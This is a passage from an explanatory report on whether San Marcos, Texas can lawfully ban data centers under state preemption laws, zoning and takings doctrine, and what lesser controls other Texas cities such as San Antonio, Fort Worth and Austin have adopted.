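The act makes it easy to sue a city. Anyone whom a preempted ordinance has injured or threatens to injure may sue, and so may a trade association that represents such a person. The act waives the city's immunity and lets a successful plaintiff recover attorney's fees. The city can recover its fees only if the court finds the suit frivolous.

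A plaintiff may sue in any county that contains part of the city, and the case stays there unless every party agrees in writing to move it. San Marcos is mostly in Hays County but extends into Caldwell and Guadalupe counties, so a developer could sue in any of the three.

HB 2127 allows plaintiffs to win a court order and legal costs, but not damages. They must give the city at least three months' notice before suing, and San Marcos could use that time to amend or repeal the ban.

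These advantages apply only to claims based on the eight codes and a separate section on animal businesses. They do not cover claims based on the general requirement that ordinances be consistent with state law. A developer who based a claim on HB 2559 or the Water Code would have to sue under other laws.

The act does not mention suits by the attorney general. A 2025 bill, SB 2858, would have let him sue cities to enforce the act, but the bill failed, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

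### The litigation over HB 2127

Houston sued the state over HB 2127 in July 2023, and San Antonio and El Paso joined. On August 30, 2023, a Travis County judge declared the act unconstitutional but did not issue an order blocking it. The state appealed, and on July 18, 2025, the Third Court of Appeals threw out the case for lack of jurisdiction (Justice Ellis, 2025, *The State of Texas v. the City of Houston*).

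The court dismissed that case without prejudice because it held that the cities had sued the wrong defendant, so cities can raise the same arguments in another suit. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional, though some news outlets described the decision as upholding the law, including Fox 7 Austin in *After 'Death Star Bill' upheld by Texas court*.

The Texas Supreme Court reasoned similarly on June 5, 2026, in State v. City of McAllen, a case about how much cities may charge telecommunications companies to use public land along streets. *Supreme Court of Texas Update* (Choyke and Newton, 2026), a summary by two of the court's lawyers, explains that the state is not automatically a proper defendant just because the Legislature passed the challenged law. The cities' real dispute was with the companies.

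San Marcos was one of the cities in the McAllen case, according to SCOTXblog's *The State of Texas v. City of McAllen*. The ruling makes it hard for San Marcos to sue the state now for confirmation that its ban is valid. The city will probably have to wait until someone sues it or a particular official acts against the ban.

The main test of HB 2127 is therefore a case against Dallas. Three residents sued the city on October 29, 2025, with lawyers from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. They filed in Denton County, which contains a small part of Dallas. They challenged 83 ordinances, according to Texas Public Radio's *Conservative think tank sues Dallas over 83 ordinances* (2025). The foundation's *Plaintiffs' First Amended Petition* (2026) shows that Associated Builders and Contractors of Texas, a trade group, later joined them.

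Dallas replied that HB 2127 is unconstitutional. It argued that the act violates the constitution's protection of home rule, is a local or special law that the constitution forbids, and changes the constitution without the required amendment process. It also called the act too vague.

Attorney General Ken Paxton joined the case to defend the law. In *Intervenor Attorney General Ken Paxton's Response* (2026), he argued that the Legislature may limit home-rule powers through general laws, and that HB 2127 qualifies because it applies to cities and counties throughout Texas. He added that because Dallas was challenging the whole statute, it would have to show that every application of it is unconstitutional.

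Paxton probably has the better argument on home rule, because the Texas Constitution makes city ordinances subject to the state's general laws. The act's vagueness is a more serious problem for him. San Marcos could cite that vagueness to argue that the Legislature never preempted zoning with unmistakable clarity, even if no court strikes down the act for being vague.

The Dallas case may not settle the question for data centers. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's examples include ordinances that require notifying the police chief when someone repairs a business printer, require restaurants to register if they allow dancing, and ban bouncing a basketball in a park. A court could rule on those ordinances and explain how to identify a field without deciding anything about zoning. In August 2026 the foundation still listed the case as pending.

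### Is a permanent ban a moratorium?

Bettencourt calls the San Marcos ordinance a "de facto ban" and argues that HB 2559's 180-day limit applies to it. Land experts told Ma that the limit does not apply because the city changed its zoning rather than issuing a moratorium.

Subchapter E, the part of state law that HB 2559 amended, defines the kinds of property and development it covers but not the word "moratorium". Texas courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, which for "moratorium" is a temporary stop.

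The rest of the subchapter fits that meaning. Its requirements for an end date, progress reports and waivers make sense for a pause while a city repairs its sewers or writes new standards, but they make little sense for a decision about which uses belong in the city.

Bettencourt's reading would also make ordinary zoning rules expire after 90 days. If a permanent ban on a use counts as a moratorium, so does San Marcos's prohibition on factories in neighborhoods of single-family houses, which has no end date either. Subchapter E covers moratoriums on part of a city as well as all of it, so the text would give Bettencourt no basis for arguing that only citywide bans count.

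He reasonably argues that a city should not escape the law by choosing a different label. Hays County's lawyers gave commissioners similar advice in February 2026, saying that calling a moratorium a "pause" probably would not matter in court (Weilbacher, 2026). But a pause and a moratorium are the same thing, while a zoning amendment has its own procedure and source of authority, and no planned end.

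Under HB 2559, a 90-day moratorium would have needed six of the seven votes on the San Marcos council, but the permanent ban passed with four. The law therefore made it harder to pause development than to ban it permanently. A judge might find that odd, but the Legislature wrote both sets of rules and could change them.

If a court accepted Bettencourt's argument, the city would have almost no defense. The ordinance did not get enough votes to be a valid moratorium. Even if it had, its first 90 days would have ended on September 14, 2026, and the longest possible extension would end on December 13.

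### How Texas courts review zoning

Bettencourt told Ma that cities "should not use zoning to ban anything everywhere in the city" and that no court had ever upheld a ban on any kind of development. This objection is about how far the zoning power extends, so it does not depend on HB 2127 or HB 2559.

Texas courts generally defer to city councils on zoning. In City of Pharr v. Tippitt (1981), the Texas Supreme Court upheld the rezoning of a vacant tract of about ten acres for multifamily housing, over neighbors' objections. The court presumed that the ordinance was valid and put a heavy burden on the challenger to show that the city did not have even debatable grounds for its decision. A zoning rule survives under this test if reasonable people could disagree about whether it serves public health, safety or welfare.

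Under that test, San Marcos would need to show only that it is debatable whether data centers would exhaust its water. It could also cite noise, demand for electricity and the shortage of heavy industrial land. A developer could point out that Highlander's forecast water use was lower than that of the homes previously approved for the land. That would be a good argument before the council, but a judge could accept it and still uphold the ban.

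The court has been stricter when a city singles out one small piece of land. In Thompson v. City of Palestine (1974), it struck down a rezoning that treated one tract in a residential area differently from the land around it, a practice known as spot zoning. That objection does not apply to the San Marcos ban, which treats every site alike.

Paterson told Ma that courts could "theoretically" uphold the ban, as long as it is consistent with the city's comprehensive plan. San Marcos revised its code partly to carry out that plan, Vision SMTX, but the plan also sets aside areas for industry and employment. A developer could argue that a large data center belongs in one of those areas. The city could answer that it still welcomes other industries there and that the plan doesn't require it to accept every kind.

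A procedural mistake could hurt the city more in court than any disagreement about policy. In Bolton v. Sparks (1962), the Texas Supreme Court invalidated a zoning amendment because the city had not followed the procedure in state law. The San Marcos council considered a draft that allowed data centers in High Industrial districts for eight weeks, then replaced it with a total ban on the night of the final vote. A plaintiff could claim that the public notice and the planning commission's report covered a materially different ordinance.

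The city would probably answer that both versions dealt with the same row of the land use matrix, and that the council had debated a total ban in public in April. It is hard to say who would win without seeing the wording of the notice and the commission's report. The city could fix a procedural error by adopting the ban again, but only if a majority of the council elected in November still supported it.

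### Excluding a lawful use from a whole city

The Texas Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether a city may use zoning to exclude an ordinary industrial use from every district. One of its closest decisions is City of Brookside Village v. Comeau (1982), about a small city near Houston that allowed mobile homes only in mobile home parks. The court upheld the restriction against a couple who had put a mobile home on their own land, using the same deferential test it applies to zoning. San Marcos's ban is broader because it excludes data centers from the entire city.

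Courts have upheld some local bans, so Bettencourt's claim that no court has ever upheld one is too broad. In 2014, New York's highest court decided in Wallach v. Town of Dryden that towns could use zoning to prohibit oil and gas production, including fracking, throughout their territory. In Texas, a federal appeals court in 2009 upheld Houston's ban on new commercial billboards against a free-speech challenge. Neither decision controls a challenge to a Texas city's zoning ban on data centers, because New York has its own preemption law and Houston's ban was part of a sign code, not zoning.

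Pennsylvania and Michigan limit citywide bans more strictly than Texas does. Pennsylvania courts require a municipality to justify completely excluding a legitimate business. Michigan law, with some exceptions, forbids a community to completely exclude a land use for which there is a demonstrated need. The Texas Legislature has not adopted such a general rule, but it has protected pawnshops, which suggests that cities could otherwise exclude them.

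A total ban faces a higher standard when the use involves a constitutional right. In Schad v. Borough of Mount Ephraim (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a New Jersey town's ban on live entertainment because entertainment is protected speech. A data center stores and transmits speech, so a company could make a similar argument. It would probably fail, because San Marcos objects to the building's effects on its surroundings, not to anyone's message, and residents can still use data centers elsewhere.

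A developer may have a better argument under the Texas Constitution, whose due-course-of-law clause protects people from arbitrary interference with their property and livelihoods. In Patel v. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2015), the Texas Supreme Court used the clause to strike down a rule requiring eyebrow threaders to complete 750 hours of training. The court looked at the rule's actual effect and found it oppressive compared with any public benefit.

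Recent cases on short-term rentals show that it is uncertain how the clause applies to zoning. In 2025 a state appeals court in Dallas upheld a temporary order blocking that city's ban on short-term rentals in residential neighborhoods. It found that the owners would probably succeed because they claimed an established right to lease their homes.

On June 18, 2026, two days after the San Marcos vote, the federal Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reached the opposite conclusion about a similar zoning rule, upholding the short-term rental ordinance in New Braunfels, the next city to the south. Fox 4's *New Braunfels short-term rental ordinance upheld by federal appeals court* (2026) reported that the homeowners challenging the ordinance had relied on both the U.S. and Texas constitutions. The court found no recognized vested right to rent out a home for short periods and accepted the city's distinctions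 between districts, according to *No Constitutional Right to STRs, Federal Court Rules in New Braunfels Case*, a summary by the rental managers' trade association, VRMA.

State courts do not have to follow the Fifth Circuit on the meaning of the Texas Constitution, so a developer would probably prefer to sue in state court. But even the Dallas decision would be of limited help, because the owners there wanted to keep renting out homes they already had, a use that Texas courts have long protected. A data center developer in San Marcos would be seeking permission for a new use. The exclusion argument is therefore less settled than the arguments about HB 2127 and HB 2559, but the presumption of validity still favors the city.

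### The state air permit argument

A developer might have a stronger preemption argument under the Texas Clean Air Act, which Bettencourt did not cite in his interview with Ma. The act bars city ordinances from outlawing anything that the act or the state environmental agency, TCEQ, has authorized.

The Texas Supreme Court applied that rule in Southern Crushed Concrete v. City of Houston (2013). TCEQ had given a company an air permit for a concrete-crushing plant, but Houston refused to issue its own permit because the site was too close to a school. The city argued that its ordinance regulated land use, not air quality, but the court ruled for the company because the city was forbidding what the state had approved.

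Data centers usually need TCEQ authorization for their backup generators. A developer who obtained it for a site in San Marcos could argue that the city was unlawfully prohibiting an approved facility.

San Marcos would have two good answers. First, an authorization for generators covers their emissions, not the server halls beside them. Second, Houston has no zoning, so the 2013 case did not involve a zoning ordinance under chapter 211. If an air permit could override zoning, a company with one could put a factory in a residential neighborhood. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that outcome, but the act's broad wording makes this argument a greater threat to the ban than the one based on HB 2127.

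### Takings and vested rights

The U.S. and Texas constitutions require the government to pay when it takes private property, and a regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the property's use severely enough. The clearest case is a rule that removes all economic value from land. The San Marcos ban does not go that far, because owners can still use their land for anything else its zoning allows.

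For a smaller loss, courts consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. Texas owners rarely win zoning cases on this basis. In Sheffield Development Co. v. City of Glenn Heights (2004), the city required larger lots after a developer had bought land there. A jury found that the change had cut the land's value in half, but the Texas Supreme Court held that the change was not a taking.

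Mayhew v. Town of Sunnyvale (1998) is even closer to John Maberry's situation. The Mayhew family had long ranched its land and wanted to build thousands of homes there, but the town refused. The court held that the family had no reasonable expectation of building so densely, given the land's history and existing zoning. Maberry hoped for the map change and rezoning he needed, but he had no right to them.

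A Texas property-rights statute also lets owners challenge some government actions that lower their land's value by at least 25 percent. It exempts most actions by cities inside their own limits, so it would be of little use against the ban.

A vested rights claim is no more promising for Maberry. Vested rights do not require a council to approve a rezoning, and the council had already refused his map amendment. Unless he had also filed for a permit or plat that gave fair notice of a data center, he had no earlier application to rely on. Even if he had, the earlier rules did not allow a data center on his land.

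An owner whose land already had industrial zoning would have a stronger case, especially if the old code would have allowed a data center there. But the Texas Supreme Court held in City of University Park v. Benners (1972) that owners do not gain a constitutional right to keep a zoning classification. The owner would still need to have filed an application before the ban to claim vested rights, or to show a very large loss to claim a taking.

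### Who could bring the case

A plaintiff must have standing, meaning a real injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. Losing money because of the ban can qualify, but merely disliking it does not. According to Choyke and Newton, the Texas Supreme Court confirmed in a May 2026 tax case that a "pocketbook injury" gives individual taxpayers standing.

Several kinds of plaintiffs could try:

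| Plaintiff | Possible injury | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Maberry, or another owner without industrial zoning | Cannot build a data center | Would still need rezoning if the ban fell |
| Owner of industrial land in the city | Lost a buyer or a planned project | Has to prove the loss was real |
| Trade association | A member's injury | Needs a member with a claim of its own |
| State of Texas | The city's violation of state law | Has to identify a law the ban violates |

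Because no project is pending, developers have no early application to protect them and would find it harder to prove an injury. RCM Hill, the developer that sued Hill County, could say it had spent more than $1 million and contracted to buy about 800 acres for over $80 million, according to Lakelander (2026). No developer has publicly described a comparable commitment inside San Marcos.

This protection may not last, because a developer could sign a contract to buy industrial land in the city and ask for permission to build. The developer might not have to apply at all. In the Mayhew case, the court excused the family from submitting more proposals because the town was certain to refuse them, and San Marcos has made its refusal just as clear. But a company that bought land after June 16 would have a weak claim for compensation, because it would have known about the ban.

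The state does not need a project to sue. In State v. Hollins (2020), the Texas Supreme Court recognized that the state suffers an injury when local officials exceed their legal powers. Paxton could therefore sue San Marcos without relying on HB 2127's provisions for private plaintiffs.

The state has already won a similar lawsuit against San Marcos. Voters there approved an ordinance to end arrests for possessing small amounts of marijuana, and the state sued to block it. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals sided with the state in April 2025, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to hear the city's case on September 12, as Filter's *Texas Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to State Rejection* (2025) reported. The case shows that the state is willing to sue, but it is weak evidence of how a court would rule on the data center ban, because state law expressly forbids cities to adopt policies against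 fully enforcing drug laws and has no such provision about data centers.

### Threats and lawsuits so far

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a lawsuit against the San Marcos ban. In June, Senator Bettencourt was confident that the state would make the city reverse the ban if a developer did not sue first. He probably could not sue on his own, because the ban does not injure him personally, but he could write a bill or press Paxton to sue.

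Some San Marcos officials were still "braced for a lawsuit" in August, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). Amanda Rodriguez seemed willing to accept one, telling the station that there were "some fights worth setting the precedent and trying".

Bettencourt has asked the attorney general about moratoriums by counties such as Hood County, but not about city zoning. There is no public record of a similar request about San Marcos. An attorney general's opinion would not bind a court, though it could discourage other cities from copying the ban. Paxton did not seek another term as attorney general, so his successor will inherit the decision in January 2027.

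No one appears to have sued Fort Worth or Denton either. Fort Worth has not yet imposed its moratorium, and Denton adopted one on December 1. A developer would have less reason to sue over a pause of 90 or 180 days, because it might end before a court ruled.

Opponents of the San Marcos ban may also prefer to wait for the Legislature, whose session begins on January 12, 2027. A developer who gave notice under HB 2127 in early December could not sue until March, in the middle of the session. Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* criticized the spread of different local rules and asked lawmakers to clarify the law, but it did not claim that the San Marcos ban was already illegal.

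## What can a city require without a ban or a pause?

Other Texas cities have restricted data centers without taking San Marcos's legal risk or waiting as long as Fort Worth. They limit the districts where a data center may go, require a council vote on each project, set building and noise standards, or attach conditions to water service and tax breaks. Robert Paterson, the University of Texas land-use specialist, told Ma that "the smartest cities in Texas" were already doing this in ways that would not provoke the Legislature.

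### Confining data centers to a few districts

Lockhart is a small city east of San Marcos. In May 2026 its council moved to define data centers in the zoning code and limit them to land zoned for heavy industry, which covers only two areas of the city. The San Marcos council had backed a similar rule in April but later passed a ban instead.

Kerrville, in the Hill Country northwest of San Antonio, also restricted where developers can build data centers. The city requires them to disclose their cooling systems and expected water use, and it must approve the water capacity. Drew Paxton, Kerrville's planning director, told Ma that in his experience an outright ban "usually ends up more contested". He did not know which direction the state would take and wanted rules in place before the first request arrived. Paris, Texas, likewise permits data centers only in the districts its ordinance names.

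Under this approach, a developer who buys a site in one of the two areas Lockhart leaves open can still build by right unless the code also requires a permit. Council member Taylor Burge said Lockhart wants to add a specific use permit for this reason, and she hopes the "intense filtration" will work as well as a ban.

If neither area had a site big enough for a large campus, a developer could argue in court that Lockhart had banned data centers in practice, and cite Burge's comment as evidence. But Lockhart would still have a better defense than San Marcos, because it could point to land where data centers are legal. State Senator Paul Bettencourt objected to the San Marcos ban mainly because it applies everywhere in the city. Burge said that Lockhart and Kerrville had avoided outright bans because they could not afford the lawsuits.

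### San Antonio's vote on every project

On October 29, 2026, the San Antonio City Council voted 9–2 to require city approval for every future data center (CultureMap San Antonio, 2026, *San Antonio City Council pulls the plug on by-right data centers*). Developers must now get the council's permission before they start construction (Sundeen, 2026, *San Antonio leaders will now have to OK every new data center*). The changes also limit where and how companies can build, and Koithan called them the city's first significant restrictions on data centers (2026, *All data centers built in San Antonio now must receive City Council*).

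The vote came a year after council member Ric Galvan, whose West Side district has seen the most data center construction, asked for a review of the industry's growth. In March 2026 Amin Tohmaz, the city's development services director, recommended waiting for the next regular revision of the development code, due to begin in January 2027. Mayor Gina Ortiz Jones wanted to move faster because "these companies are not waiting on our timelines", according to KSAT's *San Antonio City Council looks to zoning to manage data center growth* (2026). In April a council committee recommended requiring specific use zoning for all new data centers, according to the City of San Antonio's *District 6 Calls for Feedback on Proposed Data Center Regulations* (2026).

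In August, Galvan and two colleagues, Ivalis Meza Gonzalez and Teri Castillo, also asked for a moratorium. City staff advised against one, and the council discussed it on August 25. The environmental news site Deceleration counted four members in favor, three undecided and four opposed in *Data Center Moratorium Proposal Squeaks Forward in San Antonio* (2026). A moratorium needed nine of the eleven votes, so it would have fallen two short even if all three undecided members had supported it.

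Galvan wanted to stop new permits until the city had rules to protect residents. Phyllis Viagran said a moratorium "would just be a patch". Opponents talked mostly about jobs and revenue. Misty Spears said one large data center could create 4,800 construction jobs, though the San Antonio Current cited Brookings Institution research that found only a few dozen to a few hundred permanent jobs at a typical site. Spears also argued that fears about water were exaggerated. In the City of San Antonio's *District 9 Councilwoman Opposes Data Center Moratorium*, she cited the city water utility's estimate that local data centers use 0.1 percent of its drinking water, less than the utility loses through leaks.

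A zoning change was also faster than a moratorium. Tohmaz estimated that a moratorium could not begin before late December, even if the council started the process on September 3. The council changed the code about two months before that estimated start date, and the new rule does not expire after 90 days.

Staff rewrote their draft during the debate. The August 25 version would have allowed data centers by right in seven commercial and industrial districts if they were at least 500 feet from homes, schools, hospitals, nursing homes and day care centers. A staff member called 1,000 feet "a little drastic" and 100 feet too little, but staff had no research to support 500 feet. Bill Kaufman, an industry lobbyist, wanted to eliminate the rule, while environmental groups wanted a greater distance.

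By August 31, San Antonio staff had switched to "specific use authorization", the city's term for a specific use permit. According to the Greater Edwards Aquifer Alliance and Public Citizen, the new draft let the council set conditions for each project on matters such as setbacks, screening, noise, lighting, traffic and phased construction. A council with this power can require a wider buffer beside a school than beside a warehouse, and it can refuse a project that meets every written standard.

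The protection depends on who sits on the council, since a majority that favors data centers could approve all of them without changing the code. A developer whose project the council refuses would have a clear injury to sue over, which no developer in San Marcos seems to have yet. But that lawsuit would probably be about one decision, and the city could lose it and still keep the rule.

The rule also came too late to cover many of San Antonio's data centers. In August the city had at least 23 operating and 11 or 12 in development. City staff said existing ones could continue even if they did not meet the new standards, and vested rights probably protect many of those in development.

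The Greater Edwards Aquifer Alliance and Public Citizen had tried to prevent this by asking the city to stop approving plats, and its water and electric utilities to stop signing service agreements, until the new rules took effect. Granting the request would have exposed San Antonio to a lawsuit, because a freeze on plats has the same effect as a moratorium, and the city would have imposed it without the hearings and supermajority that state law requires.

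### Austin's rules for large data centers, and Dallas's delay

Austin's code had traditionally treated data centers as communication services, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council to discuss data center regulations*. On August 27, 2026, the council voted unanimously to write separate rules for them by the end of the year. Members wanted to prohibit larger data centers and draw the line "as aggressively as possible", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council votes to regulate data centers* (2026).

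Austin's city council met its deadline. On December 3 it approved regulations for large-scale data centers, including a "no negative impact" standard, according to Austin Current's *Austin approves regulations for large-scale data centers, sets 'no negative impact' standard* (2026). The article described the new legal definitions as a possible step toward a ban.

Regulating by size lets a city exempt small data centers, such as those that universities, banks and hospitals in Austin have. But the choice of measure affects which large projects a rule covers. In August Mayor Kirk Watson had the council ask for notice of any proposed data center that would use more than 20 megawatts of electricity or 85 million gallons of water a year. Highlander, the project that San Marcos rejected, would have needed 19 times that much electricity but, under the cap its developer offered, at most about a third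 of that much water, so a rule based only on that water threshold would not have covered it.

The "no negative impact" standard may be harder to defend than a numerical limit. Almost any large building adds some traffic, noise or demand for electricity, so a literal reading would exclude every large data center. A developer could challenge the standard as a hidden ban or as too vague to follow. If the city applies it through specific measurements, it will work more like an ordinary performance standard and carry less legal risk.

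Austin also faced the problem of early applications. Watson and several other members recommended freezing approvals until the rules were complete, which would have raised the same legal question as San Antonio's proposed freeze. Kaiba White of Public Citizen warned the council that without a moratorium, developers could get permits in the meantime and be exempt from the new rules. Linda Bailey, who attended the December meeting to ask for stricter regulation, had already failed to stop a large data center in her northwest Austin neighborhood.

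Dallas has made less progress. Five council members wanted a vote on creating a separate land use for data centers, according to *Data center bans have been challenged, but Dallas wants more control* (Ruby, August 14, 2026). The council does not appear to have decided by early December. Until it does, developers can still use the old category, which lets them build by right in many districts.

### Fort Worth's standards for buildings and noise

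On June 2, Fort Worth staff proposed keeping data centers as a by-right use in industrial districts but holding them to stricter physical standards than other industrial buildings. The DCIC, the advisory commission that the council created in August, built on several of the staff's proposals in its November report.

The table compares Fort Worth's existing rules with the two sets of proposed zoning and noise standards. As of early December, the council had not adopted either set.

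| Subject | Existing industrial rules | Staff proposals | DCIC recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from homes | 50 feet at the side or rear beside one- and two-family homes; 5 feet at the side or 10 at the rear beside other housing | 250 feet | 350 feet from homes and other sensitive places, and more for taller buildings |
| Noise | Industrial districts exempt from maximum sound levels | Acoustic barriers around rooftop cooling equipment; generators set back and screened | Noise assessment, performance standards, verification and enforcement |
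| Lighting | No light may spill onto nearby residential land | Residential lighting rules | Keep the current limit, review plans and measure light on site |
| Landscaping | 4 percent of the site, or a strip 30 feet deep along roads | Landscaped and evergreen buffers | Support for the staff's residential protections |

The existing rules give apartment residents very little protection. A data center can stand five feet from the side boundary it shares with an apartment complex. Buildings can be up to 55 feet tall in light industrial districts and 120 feet in medium and heavy ones, which helps explain why the DCIC wanted the required distance to increase with height.

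A larger setback can take up a lot of land. On a square 100-acre site with homes along one side, the current 50-foot setback, measured from the property line, would keep buildings off about 2.4 acres. A 250-foot setback would keep them off 12 acres, and a 350-foot setback almost 17. A developer could still fit a campus on the rest.

A large enough setback is effectively a ban. In August 2026 Tucson, Arizona, required large data centers to be at least half a mile from residential property, the San Antonio Current reported. The 100-acre site is about 0.4 miles wide, so all of it would be too close to the homes. A Texas city that copied Tucson's rule might leave no usable land for data centers and face the same legal challenge as San Marcos. Fort Worth's 350-foot setback is much easier to defend.

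The noise recommendation matters more than its wording suggests because Fort Worth currently has no maximum sound level in industrial districts. An assessment would predict a data center's noise before construction, and measurements after it opened would check the prediction. The city could then enforce the standard against the operator. The council could apply these rules only to data centers and leave other industries exempt.

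The effect of a noise limit will depend on the level the council chooses. Mayor Jones of San Antonio suggested less than 50 decibels by day and less than 45 at night. Much of the typical noise range for data centers in Virginia is above those limits, so many data centers would need more soundproofing or more distance to comply.

### What is new in the DCIC's recommendations

Of the commission's 19 recommendations, eight deal with land use and neighborhoods, five with water, four with economic effects and two with electricity. Eight of the 19 continue what the city already does, including all four on economic effects. Five build on the staff proposals, and six are new:

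- a standard technical fact sheet from companies that want city incentives for projects with heavy electricity use
- separate water meters and public reporting of water use
- a pilot study of low-frequency noise at existing data centers
- easily accessible information on backup generators, and attention in city planning to the effects of generators clustered together
- attention in city planning to the heat that large data centers give off
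- a profile of the surrounding community for each proposed data center

All six would give the city or its residents more information, but none would limit what a developer can build. The proposed limits on distance, noise and cooling are among the five that build on the staff's work. The commission therefore strengthened the June proposals without changing their basic approach. The city's list includes no proposal to require a council vote on each project or to restrict data centers to heavy industrial districts, which some residents had wanted.

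A developer who met all the standards could still build beside a neighborhood that opposed the project. But companies would know the rules before they bought land, and residents would not have to win a new political fight over each proposal.

Meanwhile, new projects can still use the old standards. Deceleration reported that the council approved a site plan for another data center in the weeks after it voted on August 11 to begin the moratorium process.

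### Proof of a grid connection

In August, Fort Worth adopted its *Ordinance Amending Ch. 14 Data Centers* (2026), which requires developers to provide proof of all necessary approvals from the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT before they can request a predevelopment conference or file for a plat, a building permit or any other city permit the data center needs.

Including plats makes the rule more useful against early filings, because a plat application can secure vested rights. A company without grid approval may therefore be unable to lock in the old standards by filing a plat application. A developer would also be most likely to challenge the rule over plats, because state law limits what a city may require before approving one.

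The rule gives Fort Worth no say over the electricity itself. Once the state agencies have approved a connection, the city has to accept the proof, even if it thinks the project would strain the local grid.

### Conditions on water service

Fort Worth also changed its water utility's policy and design criteria on August 11. New data centers in the service area must use closed-loop cooling and get a wastewater permit as a "Non-Significant Industrial User", a category for businesses that produce less industrial wastewater than major plants but still need oversight.

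The permit matters because operators usually add chemicals to cooling water to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth, and eventually have to drain some of that water. The city can require a data center to disclose its chemicals, prepare for spills, allow inspections and stay within discharge limits. These conditions protect sewers, treatment plants and the people who work in them.

A city utility's conditions can apply outside the city because they are terms of a sale, not zoning. Fort Worth cannot tell landowners outside its limits what to build. But if their land is in the utility's service area and they want city water, the utility can set reasonable terms for the connection. This could give Fort Worth some influence over the two data centers proposed in its extraterritorial jurisdiction.

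A city loses that influence if a developer can drill a well or buy water from another supplier, as Highlander's developer planned to do in San Marcos. The utility also cannot use water service to regulate unrelated matters. Texas generally requires a utility with a state-certified service area to serve qualified customers there, so a condition about cooling or wastewater is much safer than one about a building's height.

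On June 16, 2026, the same day San Marcos passed its ban, the city council of San Angelo, in West Texas, voted unanimously to add water rules for data centers to the city code. The rules require closed-loop cooling and separate meters for cooling water, and they cap the initial fill at 8 gallons per square foot of building, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *San Angelo City Council Adopts Water Use Regulations for Data Centers* (2026).

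San Angelo's cap on the first fill may be generous. For a building of 275,000 square feet, the average for Fort Worth's data centers, the cap would allow 2.2 million gallons. Highlander's developers expected a one-time fill of no more than 70,000 gallons, which the cap would allow for a building of 8,750 square feet. Unless their forecast was far too low, the requirement for closed-loop cooling will probably save much more water than the cap.

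### Tax breaks and land sales

A city can also offer incentives and, in return, ask for protections that its ordinances do not require. Chapter 380 of the Local Government Code lets a city offer grants, loans and other help to promote economic development. Chapter 312 of the Tax Code lets cities and other local governments waive part of the property tax on new investment for up to ten years. Kayla Landeros, a land law professor at Baylor University, told Ma that counties could use such deals too.

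Attaching conditions to incentives is the main way for a city to influence a data center's electricity use. The DCIC recommended that Fort Worth tie its incentives to grid-related promises that the city can verify. For instance, a company might agree to reduce its demand during shortages. Fort Worth could not impose that by ordinance, but it could refuse to pay a company that broke its promise.

A city can also set conditions when it sells land for a data center. In January 2026, San Angelo's council voted 6–1 to rezone a site for a data center proposed by Skybox. Residents had asked for conditions in the zoning or a delay for a town hall meeting. *San Angelo City Council Approves Data Center Rezoning 6-1 Amid Public Debate* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that city staff said any sale of city land for the project would require a chapter 380 agreement, which could include enforceable deed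 restrictions on use, infrastructure and performance. Deed restrictions can bind later owners, so they may last longer than a promise tied to a tax break.

These agreements bind only developers who want the city's money or land. Edged, for example, could still build at Veale Ranch without its tax break. The city also pays for every concession, so it makes little sense to bargain for a wider setback or quieter fans when an ordinance could require them for free. Austin's staff recommended offering data centers no incentives. That would save public money but leave the city with less to bargain with on matters it cannot regulate.

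### Resolutions

A resolution such as Alvin's has no legal force. Dixie Roberts, the assistant city manager, told Ma that the goal was "to get the word out" that the council did not want data centers. A developer with other options might choose a friendlier city, but a developer that already owns suitable land can ignore the resolution. Without zoning, Alvin would need to use building codes, utility terms or incentive agreements to impose enforceable requirements.

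### Choosing between the tools

No court has yet tested most of these rules against a data center, so the legal risks in this table are estimates:

| Tool | Legal risk | Projects it reaches | Council's discretion over a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited districts (Lockhart, Kerrville) | Low, but higher if little usable land remains | New ones inside the city | Little in permitted districts; broad if the site needs rezoning |
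| Vote on each project (San Antonio) | Low for the rule, higher for an unexplained refusal | New ones inside the city | Broad |
| Physical standards (proposed in Fort Worth) | Low if a normal site can meet them | New ones inside the city | Little |
| Proof of grid approval (Fort Worth) | Uncertain, especially for plats | New ones that need city permits | Almost none |
| Water service terms (Fort Worth) | Low if they relate to the water system | New utility customers, including some outside the city | Little |
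| Incentive agreements (San Angelo, Fort Worth) | Very low | Only those that want city money or land | Broad |
| Resolution (Alvin) | Almost none | None | None |

A city can combine fixed standards with case-by-case permits. New Braunfels, between San Marcos and San Antonio, has proposed requiring industrial zoning and a special use permit for every data center, along with standards for water, electricity, noise, setbacks and drainage. Developers would know what to expect, and the council could still refuse a project that met the standards but was wrong for its site.

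Written standards would also help the council defend a refusal. If a developer's own study predicts noise above the limit at nearby homes, the council can cite the study. Without a standard, the developer can more easily claim that council members gave in to a hostile crowd.

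## What happens just outside the city limits?

If San Marcos or Fort Worth turns a developer away, the developer may be able to build a few miles down the road on unincorporated land, where local rules are weaker. Many developers already preferred such land before San Marcos passed its ban. Nearly half of the planned data centers in Texas are on unincorporated land, compared with 12 percent of existing ones, according to Pulitzer Center's *Data Centers Threaten To Change Small Texas County* (2026), a republished Texas Tribune investigation. Cheap land, available power, fiber-optic lines and a lack of local restrictions drew developers to Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, which received eight proposals in ten months.

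City bans therefore did not start this shift, though they could add to it. Developers kept out of San Marcos could build nearby in unincorporated Hays County, where at least two projects have been proposed. San Antonio has a similar problem. Koithan (2026), in *Texas data center pause isn't stopping construction of facilities*, reported that a 460,000-square-foot data center near Castroville, just outside San Antonio, was going ahead in October 2026 because a pause ordered by Governor Greg Abbott did not block construction permits.

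### What a city can do in its ETJ

The width of a city's extraterritorial jurisdiction (ETJ) depends on its population. It extends up to 3.5 miles beyond the limits of a city the size of San Marcos and up to 5 miles beyond Fort Worth's, except where it meets another city's territory. A city has some say over how owners divide and lay out land there, but little over what they build:

| Power | Inside the city | In the ETJ | Beyond the ETJ |
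|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |
| Review of plats | City | City or county, by agreement | County |
| City building permits | Required | Generally not required | Not required |
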